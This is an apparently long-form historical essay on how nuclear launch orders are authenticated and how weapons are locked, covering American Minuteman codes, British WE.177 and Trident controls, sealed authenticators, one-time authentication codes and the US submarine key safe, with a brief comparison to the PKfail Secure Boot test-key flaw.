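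Normally a crew in a second launch center also had to vote for a launch. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, describes an exception in which a single vote starts a timer of at least 30 minutes. When the timer runs out, all 50 missiles in the squadron launch unless another crew has vetoed the vote. The exception lets one surviving crew carry out an order after an attack has killed the other four crews. It could also let a rogue crew succeed if the other crews were dead or failed to react. The veto was a real safeguard in peacetime, when four other crews would have had half an hour to notice the vote, but like the other safeguards it depended on people.

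Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, corrected Blair's description of the Minuteman locks as permissive action links. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) pointed out that a permissive action link is part of the weapon and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier, whereas the Minuteman panel controlled only the missile's launch. A thief who took the warhead off a missile would not have to deal with the panel. By 2014 Blair was describing the device as a coded switch that enabled the missile for launch.

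Bellovin also argued that permissive action links were for weapons that might be captured, and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". That is too strong, because Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had listed unauthorized use by American troops among the things the links should prevent. But Bellovin's argument helps explain why SAC felt so little urgency, since no foreign army was going to capture missiles in Montana and SAC trusted its own officers.

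Setting a lock to zeros can be reasonable if another lock takes over. Blair explains that the bombs carried by bombers had permissive action links, which were active while the bombs were in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto aircraft on alert, they set those locks to zeros and relied instead on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. The Minuteman crews had no second lock until 1977.

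### Rivet Save

SAC changed the panels as part of Rivet Save, a project to save money on crews. Under the old schedule, two crews traveled to each site together for a tour of 36 to 40 hours and took turns underground. *An Analysis of the Effects of the Rivet Save Modification*, a 1981 thesis by Air Force captains Anderson and Barnett, gives the usual pattern as 12 hours on duty, 12 hours resting above ground and 12 more on duty. A crew was therefore away for 36 hours to do 24 hours of work. If its members could sleep underground, one at a time, they could do the same 24 hours in one stretch and go home, and the Air Force would need a third fewer officers.

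The obstacle was two-person control, which required both officers to be awake. In *Minuteman Missile Crew Fatigue and 24-Hour Alerts*, Storm and Gray (1978) studied 12 crews in Montana in July 1977, as the new schedule came in. On duty, the officers slept an average of 5.9 hours, usually in two or three blocks. Only one officer could sleep at a time, so for about 12 hours of every 24 only one was awake. If these crews were typical, about half of the 100 Minuteman launch centers had a single officer awake at any given moment.

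With the old panel, that officer would have had the enable code and hours to tamper with the rest. Rivet Save added two protections. Tamperproof seals on the sensitive components would show the sleeping partner, on waking, whether anyone had already opened them. The unlock code now came from outside, with the order, so the missiles could not be enabled before it arrived.

In one respect the code was better than the second person's check it replaced, because two officers without the code could not launch even if they had agreed to act together.

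Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty even before Rivet Save and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. If so, the two-person rule was only partly followed, and Rivet Save made an existing habit official while adding the lock that the habit required.

Rivet Save was almost complete when Blair's 1977 article came out. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) chronology shows that Air Force headquarters authorized the project on 6 September 1974 and that Boeing got approval to start making the new panels in February 1976. Between October 1977 and March 1978, SAC cut its Minuteman crews by about 600 people. Blair's 2004 column could leave the impression that his article brought the locks into use, and Bellovin credited the article with a swift official response. By 2015, however, Blair himself attributed the change to SAC's wish to save on crews.

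People later relaxed the new rules too. One of the two officers on duty may sleep only while the launch center's blast door is shut. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that crews in North Dakota and Montana broke this rule in the spring of 2013. An intruder could have reached the keys and the authentication codes, but would not have found the code that enables the missiles.

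### Why nominal codes arise

SAC's incentives would have pushed most organizations toward the zeros, so the code doesn't show that SAC was unusually reckless. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by Commonplace Facts, does call its priorities unwise, though with the benefit of hindsight. SAC existed to launch when ordered, and it would have failed if a crew received a valid order and could not unlock its missiles. Nobody would ever know if the lock worked perfectly for 30 years and prevented a disaster. The lock mostly benefited the public, at home and abroad, while SAC bore the risk that it would block an ordered launch.

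Both sides could accept the same figures and still disagree about the lock. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that requiring a code from outside would leave 20 of 1,000 missiles stuck in their silos in a war, and that without it there was a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an unauthorized launch. A commander judged on wartime performance sees a loss of 20 missiles and nothing visible in return. For everyone else, 980 missiles deter an enemy about as well as 1,000, and over 30 years the lock removes a 0.3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

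The time needed to enter the code was probably a minor drawback. Blair recalled that his crew could go from receiving an order to firing in 60 seconds. Dialing in 12 characters at two seconds each would add 24 seconds. The code also traveled in the same message as the order, so if the message was lost, the crew would not have been entitled to launch anyway. The more serious worry was that the order might arrive readable but the code garbled, or that a surviving commander could send an order but did not have the codes. Keeping the code in the launch center removed both worries.

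An organization that doesn't want a lock can avoid an argument by installing it and setting the code to all zeros. If it refused to install the lock, it would have to defend that refusal to the officials who want one. Once the lock is in place, those officials can see it and stop asking, even though the code makes it useless. McNamara had checked that the hardware was going in, but inspecting it would not have shown him what setting the crews used, and secrecy made outsiders less likely to ask.

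Ordinary tests would not have found the problem either. In early 1974 SAC ran the first of a series of exercises in which crews sent launch commands to real missiles modified so that they would not fly. The chronology records that all 11 missiles in the exercise responded correctly. This was good evidence that the force could launch when ordered, but missiles would pass such a test as easily with a nominal code as with a real one, and perhaps more easily, since the crew can't enter a nominal code wrongly. To test the lock, an inspector would have had to ask a crew to enable the test missiles without a valid order, and count it as a success if the crew failed.

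SAC's incentives changed when it wanted to cut its crews. It needed something to replace the second person before it could let officers sleep on duty, and using the lock for this saved 600 positions. After 15 years without a working unlock code, SAC paid for one out of a project to reduce staff. The change came later to American missile submarines, which had no unlock code from outside until 1997, and never came to the Royal Air Force, which armed its bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock until it retired them.

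### Test keys in commercial computers

A similar failure affected ordinary computers for more than a decade. Most modern PCs have Secure Boot, which is supposed to let the machine start only with software that carries a valid digital signature. The platform key is at the top of this system, and whoever holds its secret half can decide which other signatures the machine accepts. Each manufacturer is meant to create its own platform key and guard it.

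Many manufacturers build their startup software on code from a supplier, American Megatrends International. That code included a test key for trying out Secure Boot during development. The key's certificate carried the words "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers were supposed to replace it before selling anything. In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed that many had not. It called the problem PKfail and found test keys in hundreds of models, including some from Acer, Dell and Intel. The earliest cases dated from 2012.

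By then the secret half of one of these keys had leaked. Someone had posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in a file protected by a four-character password. Using any characters on a keyboard, there are about 81 million such passwords, which a computer can try quickly. An attacker who had the key and administrator access to an affected machine could make Secure Boot accept malicious software that runs before the operating system starts.

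The manufacturers' incentives were much like SAC's. A manufacturer that makes its own key must store it safely for years and keep it available for updates, while most of the benefit goes to customers who will never see it. With the test key, Secure Boot was on, genuine software started normally, and a buyer who checked the settings would find nothing wrong.

But PKfail was much easier to detect than the zeros. To check the setting of a Minuteman panel, an inspector needed access to a launch center and might have learned a working code. Anyone can read the public half of a platform key from the machine without learning the secret half, and in this case the warning was written on the certificate. Manufacturers could have found the test keys with a simple search before shipping, but some kept selling machines with them for 12 years.

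## British weapons without unlock codes

Britain's submarine missiles take no unlock code from outside the submarine. The WE.177, a nuclear bomb that the Royal Air Force (RAF) began to receive in 1966 and gave up in 1998, took no outside code either. The BBC television program *Newsnight* reported the absence of codes for both weapons on 15 November 2007. It had also found papers from 1966 in which a government adviser asked for coded locks and the Royal Navy objected.

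### The bomb and its key

Security researcher Bruce Schneier's *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007) quotes the program's account of how to arm the bomb. Two screws held a panel shut, and a thumbnail or a coin could undo them. Behind the panel were dials, turned with an Allen key, for choosing the size of the explosion and whether it would happen in the air or on the ground. To arm the bomb, someone put a bicycle-lock key into a switch and turned it 90 degrees. One person could do all of this, because there was no code and no second key.

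A reader of Schneier's post recognized the cylindrical lock as a type often used on electrical switches, and argued that it was there to prevent accidents, not theft. The project's files give this some support. According to *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Walker, 2019), the project's steering committee decided in 1964 to add a "safety lock" to keep people away from the setting switches, where tampering could have caused an irregular detonation or a dud. This may not be the lock that *Newsnight* showed, since the dials shown on the program needed only a coin and an Allen key.

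Setting off the bomb took more than turning the key. Walker found that a nuclear explosion required at least five separate inputs or actions, as well as the right power supply and release conditions from the aircraft. A thief with a bomb and a key would have had to imitate these inputs and conditions. They were less of an obstacle to a pilot on alert, who already had the aircraft. The Jaguar, one of the types that carried the bomb, had only one seat, so there was no second crew member to intervene.

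The RAF relied on guards and procedures. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's post, who said he had served with a Tornado squadron in Germany, recalled a heavily guarded entrance, armed police patrolling day and night, and a reserve force on call. A pilot once asked him to step back from the arming panel, and he suspected the pilot was embarrassed about the key. The account is plausible, but nobody can check it. Guards like these are good at stopping outsiders, but they have to let the pilot through.

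On Royal Navy ships, a physical key served in place of an unlock code. Around 1970, officials drew up procedures that required ships to keep the "strike enabling keys" and the tables for authenticating signals in a combination safe inside another safe, under a two-man rule. Walker writes that political control depended on the physical security of those keys and tables. But the ship carried the bomb, the key and the means of checking an order, so nothing required to use the bomb was held only in London. During the Falklands operation of 1982, four British warships had live WE.177s aboard, about 8,000 miles from the ministers responsible for controlling them.

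The RAF kept WE.177 nuclear bombs in Germany from the early 1970s and on Cyprus until January 1975. The bombs were therefore on Cyprus during the fighting of 1974, when the American defense secretary was worried about US nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey. Another defense of the simple lock, that no foreign government could have seized a British bomb, wrongly assumes that the bombs never left bases in Britain.

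### The argument of 1966

Solly Zuckerman, the adviser who wanted locks, told the defence secretary, Denis Healey, that the government would need to be certain its weapons were under "some form of 'ironclad' control". The Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might, in difficult circumstances, "act in defiance of their clear orders". *British nukes were protected by bike locks* (Smith, 2007) quotes both. The Navy won, and neither its weapons nor the RAF's bombs had coded locks.

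The Navy treated the lock as an accusation. But putting a lock on every weapon doesn't single anyone out, and the Navy's own two-man rule also assumed that one officer might do something wrong. "Difficult circumstances" were also part of the reason for having locks, as Wiesner had recognized. An officer under pressure might break his orders believing he was doing his duty.

British ministers at least knew they were choosing weapons without a coded lock. Healey could see this from the advice he was given, whereas McNamara thought his missiles had a working lock.

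A better argument against locks applied to submarines, which were about to take over the main nuclear role from the RAF's bombers. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), which quotes declassified files, explains how the two forces differed. Bombers could take off at a warning and come home if no order followed, but they could not wait in the air for long. The government therefore gave the RAF's commander standing authority to retaliate if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach any minister. Because a submarine can stay hidden for weeks, the government saw no need to give the fleet's commander the same authority, but it had to decide what a captain should do if no order ever came.

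Britain is small, and its leaders and headquarters are close together. Plans from the 1980s named two deputies who could order a nuclear strike in the prime minister's place, one in Whitehall and the other at the fleet's headquarters in Northwood, on the edge of London. Groups of ministers would scatter around the country as war approached, but a surprise attack might kill the prime minister and both deputies before any group had left. If the unlock codes were only in London, the submarine would survive but be unable to fire its missiles, and an enemy who knew this would have a reason to strike first.

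This reasoning doesn't justify the bicycle-lock key. The RAF's commander could have held codes for the bombs along with his authority to use them, and American bombs of the period had locks that a pilot could open in flight. The British bombs probably had no codes because they were old, the locks would have cost money and the services did not want the locks.

### How an order reaches the submarine

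Britain has four missile submarines, and since 1969 at least one has always been on patrol. Rear Admiral John Gower, who used to run nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, gives the fullest public account of their control in *United Kingdom* (2019). In his account, the prime minister authenticates a firing message, normally in a bunker under the ministry, and two operators handle it at every later stage. On the submarine, two officers authenticate it, neither of whom may be the captain. They decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material, which match the two sets used in London.

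*Trident on the Radio* (Acton, 2008) quotes a BBC caption describing how the submarine's executive officer carries the printed message to the control room, holding it in the air, while another officer walks behind to make sure nobody swaps it. The captain also has a key to turn. In March 2025, the crew of HMS Vanguard showed Prime Minister Keir Starmer where they keep the launch key (The Japan Times, 2025).

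The Navy often tests this chain with dummy orders, and crews follow some of them as far as a simulated launch. The drills use entirely separate encryption, so a crew cannot mistake a practice order for a real one. Gower says that in more than 50 years the system has never failed to deliver a test message.

These checks all concern whether an order is genuine, and none of them withholds anything the crew needs to fire. Gower writes that the system has no permissive action links, "either physical or electronic", and that each submarine evidently sails with all the information it needs for a launch. *Nuclear Command and Control* adds that the boat's officers control the safes that hold the arming material. Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, quotes an official reply that "only the prime minister can authorise" the use of British nuclear weapons. That reply refers to the right to order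 a launch, since the officers already have the means to carry one out.

### The letters of last resort

The same safes hold a letter from the prime minister, to be read only if the government no longer exists. According to a 1980s briefing paper quoted by Thin Pinstriped Line, the captain was to open an envelope from the fleet's commander if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. That envelope contained the conditions for opening a second one, from the prime minister.

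The captain cannot radio home to ask, because a transmission could reveal the submarine's position. One of the last tests, carried out over several days, is whether BBC Radio 4's morning news program *Today* has gone off the air. The historian Peter Hennessy reported this, and Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) retells it, along with the four instructions that a former planner told Hennessy the letter might contain:

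- Put yourself under American command, if the United States still exists.
- Go to Australia, if it still exists.
- Retaliate.
- Use your own judgement.

A crew checks an order against a sealed authenticator, but in the last resort it has no order to check, and the sealed letter takes the order's place. The letter doesn't unlock the missiles, which would work even if nobody opened it. The four hours of silence, the two envelopes and the radio test are rules that the crew has to enforce on itself.

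Another reason to guard the letter's contents is that if an enemy learned a prime minister had written "do not retaliate", the submarine would not deter an attack in the situation the letter was written for. Only the sitting prime minister knows what the letter says, and officials burn the old letters when a new prime minister takes office. The worry is realistic, because Healey later said that he would not have retaliated even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain, and that he had to hide this during exercises to keep his job, according to The American Prospect (2008). James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said he would have retaliated.

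### What the crew could do

In a reply to *Newsnight* quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, the Ministry of Defence said that a launch takes a coordinated effort by key individuals from a crew of 150, and that safeguards like permissive action links are therefore "not relevant" to missile submarines.

Requiring the crew's cooperation protects well against a lone madman, but less well against a captain whom the others trust. Most of the 150 crew members never see the message and would do their jobs in good faith once they heard it was genuine. The few who check it live together under the captain's command, cut off from other sources of information. Suppose four officers are essential and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking part in a misuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all four take part is 1 in a trillion. If one rogue captain in ten could persuade or deceive the other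 three, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

Honest officers could also conclude from a long silence that Britain had been destroyed when the fault was in their own receivers. The repeated tests make this unlikely. Requiring an unlock code from outside the submarine would prevent a launch based on that mistake, since nobody in London would have sent the code. But it would also stop the submarine from firing if Britain really had been destroyed.

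As a compromise, submarines could sail with their weapons locked, and London could send the unlock code as a crisis grew. The crew could then act alone by the time an attack was likely. This would delay firing very little, because British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. It would fail only in a surprise attack with no preceding crisis, which British intelligence assessors considered unlikely even in the 1960s. The government replied in the 1980s briefing paper that if the Russians discovered such a gap, the deterrent would no longer be credible in all circumstances. The disagreement is about whether the gap would tempt anyone to attack, and whether closing it is worth giving every crew the means to fire on every patrol.

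Trust doesn't guarantee that a crew will fire either. Robert Forsyth, a former second in command of a Polaris submarine, the type before today's, wrote in reply to Gower's paper that he and his captain had agreed not to fire at once unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. If *The Archers*, a long-running radio soap opera, was on as usual, they would pause and might break radio silence to call home. Gower called this insubordination that left a "gaping hole" in Britain's security. Forsyth thought it responsible, and argued that the captain's key exists so that the captain can refuse. By Gower's account, the crew doesn't know the targets, so a captain would have little information with which to judge an order.

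Their agreement might have prevented a disaster if the order was false, or made the deterrent fail if it was real. A code from London could not have made them launch, because a lock can only prevent a launch.

### A clean record

Nobody is known to have used a British nuclear weapon without authority, and a launch or explosion would have been impossible to hide. This record is evidence that the risk is not large. If the chance of an unauthorized launch were 5% a year, the chance of having none in the 57 years since continuous patrols began would be only about 1 in 20.

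The clean record is much weaker evidence against smaller risks. At 1% a year, a clean record over the same period would still be more likely than not, and at 1 in 1,000 a year its probability would be 94%. Even that lowest risk amounts to roughly a 5% chance of a launch over the next 57 years, which few people would knowingly accept. Also, no crew on patrol has yet faced the situation the letters are for, in which they would have to decide alone while frightened and grieving.

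We would learn more from failed attempts and private plans, but they rarely become public. Forsyth left the Navy in 1981, and his superiors seem not to have known of his agreement with his captain until he wrote about it decades later. That agreement made a launch less likely, but the Navy might have been just as slow to notice one that made a launch more likely.

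## Sealed authenticators and the locked key on American submarines

Until 1997, American missile submarines, like British ones, carried everything their crews needed to fire. Crews relied mainly on a sealed authenticator to tell whether an order was real. In October of that year, the Navy added a second safeguard by locking one essential key in a safe that the crew could open only with a number from the order.

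### How a sealed authenticator works

A sealed authenticator is a short string of characters that nobody can read without breaking open the package that holds it. According to the essay *Thrawn Rickle 33*, people make and distribute the packages under continuous two-person control. Every package in a set contains the same characters, which nobody knows. Presumably headquarters opens its own package when it writes an order and puts the characters in the message.

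In *Nuclear Nike Launch Authentication Procedures*, two veterans, DeCosta and Federico (2016), describe how crews checked the nuclear orders they received. DeCosta flew on Navy patrol aircraft that could carry a nuclear depth bomb. The authenticators were kept in a metal box with two padlocks, and the navigator and the copilot each had one key. When a particular group of letters came over the radio, they opened the box, took out two "snap cards", broke them in half and pulled out a slip of paper. Both men wrote down the characters in the message and compared them with the slip. Army units in Europe called their authenticators "cookies" and kept them in a safe with two locks, one for an officer and one for a sergeant. The order specified which cookie to open.

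Submarine crews followed much the same procedure. Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain who managed weapons safety work at the Applied Physics Laboratory, explains it in the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide*, written to correct the film of that name. The value in the order had to match the sealed one "bit for bit". The message also had to be in exactly the right format, its other values had to decode properly into forces, targets and a strike time, and the whole order had to make sense in the circumstances. The captain then announced over the loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed, and the executive officer made a similar announcement by telephone. The weapons crew could act only after hearing both. Drills use different words, so a crew never hears the real announcement during a drill.

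The match has to be exact because accepting near matches would help a forger. Suppose the value had six characters, each a letter or a digit. A crew that allowed one wrong character would accept 211 different values instead of one, so a guess would be 211 times as likely to succeed. If static garbles a character in a genuine order, the crew is better off waiting for a repeat than accepting a near match.

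An authenticator works only once. While the package is intact, the seal is evidence that nobody aboard has read the value inside. After the crew opens it, everyone present knows the value, and anyone who picked up the message may know it too. DeCosta recalls that the orders for his aircraft nearly always went out unencrypted. If crews accepted the same value again, they couldn't tell a new order from a recording of the old one.

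Every other crew's copy becomes unusable at the same moment, because it contains the same symbols. Losing a package or opening one by accident has the same effect, so headquarters has to be able to cancel a set everywhere at once. *Thrawn Rickle 33* says headquarters also cancels sets at random. A spy who has secretly copied a value therefore can't count on it staying valid.

### What a match proves

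A match proves that whoever wrote the order had the contents of a matching package. If the custodians have done their jobs, the writer was at a headquarters entitled to send orders. A match cannot show that the order is lawful or that the president is sane. Major Hering, an Air Force officer, once raised that problem. Schneier (2011) comments in *Authenticating the Authenticators* that any chain of authentication ultimately rests on trust.

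A match also doesn't prove that headquarters wrote the rest of the order. In the published descriptions, the package contains the same symbols whatever the target. If an enemy intercepted a genuine order, kept it from the crews and sent it on with a different war plan, the unchanged authenticator value would still match.

In practice this would be hard, because the enemy would need to know how to encode another plan and would have to block the original. In a late Cold War article for the Naval Submarine League, John Weinstein of the Navy staff listed the ways an order could reach a submarine: command aircraft, relay aircraft always in the air over the Atlantic and Pacific, ground stations and ships, on frequencies from extremely low to ultra high. But these obstacles come from the radio network and the coding of the plans, and the authenticator itself doesn't prevent the change.

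### One-time authentication codes

Mathematicians have a theory of codes that protect the content of an order as well as its origin, and work on nuclear command drove its development. *Nuclear Command and Control*, by the security engineer Ross Anderson, introduces it with a small example. A commander can send one of two orders, "Attack Russia" or "Attack China", as a number from 000 to 999. Beforehand, the commander and a subordinate agree on a secret key with two parts:

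- Even numbers mean Russia and odd numbers mean China.
- A genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337.

Only 12, 349 and 686 pass the second test. The commander can send 12 or 686 for Russia, or 349 for China. The subordinate divides the number by 337 and checks the remainder, then whether the number is odd or even.

Now suppose an enemy controls the radio link and knows the scheme but not the key. If no genuine order has gone out, the enemy has to guess. There are 337 possible remainders, from 0 to 336, so any number the enemy sends has a 1 in 337 chance of passing. This attack is called *impersonation*. The enemy also doesn't know which orders are even, so the chance of successfully forging an attack on a chosen country is 1 in 674. (The enemy must not get unlimited tries, because sending every number from 0 to 336 would be certain to produce one that passed.)

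The code fails completely once the enemy intercepts a genuine order. Suppose the order is 12 and the enemy adds 337 to get 349. The remainder is still 12, so the number passes the check. But 337 is odd, so adding it turns an even number into an odd one, and the order now means China. This attack, called *substitution*, works every time, even though the enemy still doesn't know which remainder the subordinate is checking for.

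A better code has to keep both chances low. One standard way uses the same number, 337, with two secret numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 336. The commander numbers the possible orders, and sends the order number *m* in the open along with a check value:

check value = remainder of (*a* × *m* + *b*) when divided by 337

If *a* is 45 and *b* is 100, order 1 has the check value 145 and order 2 has 190. An enemy who sees "order 1, 145" and wants to send order 2 has to add *a* to 145. But the enemy can't learn anything about *a* from the message, because for each of the 337 possible values of *a*, exactly one *b* would have produced 145. The chance of a successful substitution is therefore 1 in 337, the same as for impersonation.

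This code needs a longer key than Anderson's. It has 337 × 337, or 113,569, possible keys, while Anderson's has 674. Designers look for the shortest key that keeps both chances below a chosen limit, which in real systems is far lower than 1 in 337. Galois Counter Mode, which grew partly out of this research, is designed for a limit of 1 in 2¹²⁸ for both. It is now the most common encryption method in modern security software.

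These codes are *unconditionally secure*. A faster computer doesn't help the enemy, because every key that fits the intercepted message is equally likely. But this is true only if the commander uses each key once. If the commander sent order 1 with 145 and later order 2 with 190 under the same key, the enemy could subtract 145 from 190 to find that *a* is 45, work out that *b* is 100, and forge any order from then on.

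No public source shows whether American launch orders contain a check value that depends on the plan. The veterans describe only a fixed string. Even if the sealed string does not serve as such a check, another part of the message might.

### The Navy's case against a lock

A sealed authenticator helps a crew recognize a genuine order, but it can't stop a crew that decides to fire without an order. By the late 1970s, Minuteman crews and most bomber crews needed a code from outside to use their weapons, and critics asked why submarine crews did not.

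The Navy answered that a launch already required too many people for anyone to carry one out improperly. Weinstein quotes Navy memos from 1984 and 1986 that describe the procedure. A two-person team had the keys to the fire control system, which prepares the missiles. Only the captain had the keys to the launcher system, and only the weapons officer controlled the firing key. The captain, the executive officer and the two-person team each checked the order independently. The captain and the executive officer then each had to give authorization separately, and the captain could stop the launch at any time.

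According to the 1986 memo, these measures would stop a group as well as an individual. But only about five people held a key or checked the order, and they all lived on the same boat. As on British submarines, the rest of the crew would act in good faith. They relied on two announcements, which the captain and the executive officer could make without a genuine order.

In a letter to the Naval Submarine League from about 1987, Jerry Miller made two other arguments, one about honor and one about reliability. He thought the critics, who had held a conference on the subject at Harvard in February 1986, did not understand the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers. He also argued that if a lock made the submarine's missiles noticeably less likely to fire, they would deter an enemy less. Miller didn't claim to know how large this effect was, and suggested that some younger officers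 model it.

The reliability argument was the better of the two, but it was hard to reconcile with the Navy's claims about its radios. Weinstein wrote that an order sent from Washington would reach the submarines, and that tests by an agency outside the Navy had found that contact with boats on alert had been almost unbroken for two decades. If so, putting a code in the order would rarely leave a submarine unable to fire.

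The Navy also hardened its position because it suspected the critics' motives. Admiral Holland, who had directed nuclear warfare on the Navy staff, recalls in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* that supporters of land-based missiles, who were competing with submarines for money, raised the issue first. Academics took it up later, and Holland thought their real aim was disarmament. He may have been right about some of them, but their motives did not affect whether five officers could fire a missile.

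### The 1992 commission

The dispute ended after a review of all American nuclear weapons and their control systems. Senator Sam Nunn and President George H. W. Bush had each pressed for the review. The Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction commission, under former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, reported in 1992. Most of its report is still secret, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the parts the government has released. The commission had to consider whether coded locks on weapons at sea were desirable and feasible. It also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch, but little is publicly known about what became of that idea.

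According to Lyman, the commission made few recommendations about submarines, and the most dramatic was to lock a critical part of the launch system in a safe aboard the boat. The crew would not be able to open the safe until someone outside sent the combination with a launch order. Lyman calls this use control rather than a permissive action link because it locks neither the warheads nor the missile tubes.

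Defense Secretary Dick Cheney accepted the findings and told the Navy to comply. President Clinton later turned the instruction into a presidential directive. The Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (September 1994) announced that every nuclear weapons system, "including submarines", would have coded control devices by 1997. NTI, working from secondary sources, dates the completion to 1996 or 1997. Lyman writes more exactly that the Navy fitted the safes in the summer of 1997 and that the system was fully in force on 1 October.

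Lyman gives two reasons for the change of mind. The Cold War was over, so the commission was willing to accept a slightly less ready submarine force in exchange for a lower risk of nuclear war. A second value from outside would also give a captain more confidence that an order was real. Lyman stresses that neither reason concerned a rogue crew, and says the commission considered the rogue-crew argument and found it "fallacious".

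The public can't check Lyman's explanation against the commission's reasoning. But the commission's instructions asked it to consider protection against unauthorized use, and a safe that the crew can't open is an odd remedy if the crew poses no risk. Captains could have had a second authenticator to compare without losing access to their own key. Lyman's explanation may well be sincere, but it let the Navy accept the lock without admitting that its critics had been right. The Air Force had likewise accepted a working lock on Minuteman because it wanted to let officers sleep on duty.

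### The captain's key

The Navy's engineers had to choose which part to lock up, and their requirements ruled out most candidates. Crews still had to be able to test and maintain the system at sea and in port, fire test missiles from a submarine that was also carrying armed ones, and throw a missile overboard in an emergency. A new captain had to be able to account for every key. The lock had to work with both types of Trident missile, and it could not alter equipment shared with Britain, whose submarines were not getting the lock.

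They chose the key to the Captain's Indicator Panel, which the captain uses to permit a launch. The key was small and already kept in the safe with the sealed authenticators. Moving it to another safe probably let the engineers leave the missiles and most of the launch equipment unchanged.

The submarine's new safe has two combination locks set to the same combination, and opening either one opens the safe. The second lock is there in case the first one jams. If each lock had a 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of both jamming would be 1 in a million. The second lock doesn't help if someone has set both to the wrong combination. Two locks are usually meant to stop anyone from getting in alone, as on the Army's safe for cookies, where the locks had different combinations and both had to be open.

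A team based ashore sets the combination. It works in two groups that each know only half, which is a form of split knowledge. Knowing half makes the rest much easier to guess, but the people who know half are ashore while the safe is at sea.

A submarine crew derives the combination from an unlock value that the order already carried for other weapons. The Navy could not add the combination to the order because one message has to serve missiles, bombers and submarines, and the Navy was not allowed to make that message longer or change its format. The NSA helped the Navy work out the method.

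The method is secret, but a simple example shows how it could work. Suppose the order contains the value 583214 and the submarine carries a random conversion number, 207950. The crew adds them digit by digit, dropping any tens, and gets 780164, the combination to the safe. A crew member who reads the conversion number in peacetime learns nothing about the combination, because every combination is still possible. Each submarine could have its own conversion number and combination, even though all receive the same message.

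Deriving the combination need not delay the launch, because some of the crew do it while others carry out the remaining preparations. If those preparations took ten minutes and opening the safe took three, the submarine would still be ready in ten. Lyman reported that the system, after more than a year in service, had worked as designed in exercises and test launches.

Those tests show that an honest crew can get the key out on time. A crew that wanted the key without an order would have tools and weeks to use them. Lyman doesn't explain how the safe resists cutting, or what stops someone from wiring around the switch that the key turns. The lock probably protects best against an impulsive decision or an honest mistake, and less well against a patient conspiracy.

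### Why two values are better than one long one

The sealed authenticator stayed in use, so a launch order must now contain two correct secrets. Separate organizations create, distribute and install the two secrets along independent paths. According to Lyman, they come together only at the highest levels of command.

The Navy could have kept one secret and made it longer. That would have made guessing harder, but guessing was not the main danger. The table compares one 12-digit value with two 6-digit values, using an invented figure of 1 in 1,000 for the chance that any one path leaks, and the same for the chance that an error in making or installing a value spoils it:

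| | One 12-digit value | Two 6-digit values on separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing everything in one try | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion |
| Chance that leaks below the top expose everything | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Result of a leak at the top, where the values meet | Everything exposed | Everything exposed |
| Chance that an error blocks a real order | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500 |

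A longer value is no safer from theft, but to forge an order that passes both tests, a thief needs to corrupt two organizations. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the two paths are independent. If the same courier carried both secrets, or one contractor made both, the odds could again be close to one in a thousand.

Using two values also makes a theft easier to notice. If the authenticator matches but the safe stays shut, the crew knows something is wrong. The cause might be a garbled message, a badly set lock, or a forger who has stolen only one of the two secrets. With a single value, a forger who had stolen it would not cause a mismatch that the crew could notice.

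The two checks also fail in different ways. The authenticator check relies on people to compare characters, and frightened people may see the match they expect. A crew that mistook a drill for the real thing might convince itself that the characters agreed, but that belief wouldn't open the lock.

The second value does little against substitution. Both values travel in the same message, so an enemy who captured a genuine order would have both. Unless one depends on the war plan, both would still be correct after the enemy changed the target.

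A canceled order would also leave the crew with the captain's key and the knowledge of how to open the safe. If every submarine can use the same value from the message, an order meant for one boat would let the others open their safes too. Anderson points out that a command system needs a way to replace its codes after a crisis in which leaders release weapons and then stand them down. For the submarines, that would mean new authenticators for the whole fleet and a visit from the shore team to every boat that had received the message.

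## The president's authentication card and how it was lost

An American submarine crew can check that an order came from a headquarters, but the headquarters must first check that the person asking for the order is the president. It does this with the code on the president's plastic card, nicknamed the "biscuit". Two officers who served under Bill Clinton say a card went missing during his presidency, and one of them says the Pentagon took months to find out.

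### What the card proves

In January 1962 President Kennedy wanted to know what he should say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike, and how the person taking the call would know it was him. According to the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), a set of declassified papers with commentary, Kennedy expected to be able to start an emergency conference with the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs himself, and a naval aide then began running random drills so that the war room could practice setting one up. Nobody has published the date of the first authentication card. Burr (2025), in *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*, says only that presidents carried one by Jimmy Carter's time, "if not before".

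According to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), officers in the war room listen while the president talks to advisers, and then take a few seconds to check the president's code. The war room and its alternates already have everything else the order needs. The card therefore guards against an impostor on the telephone, but not against the officers at the command center. If enough of them agreed, they could, without hearing from the president, write an order that every crew would accept.

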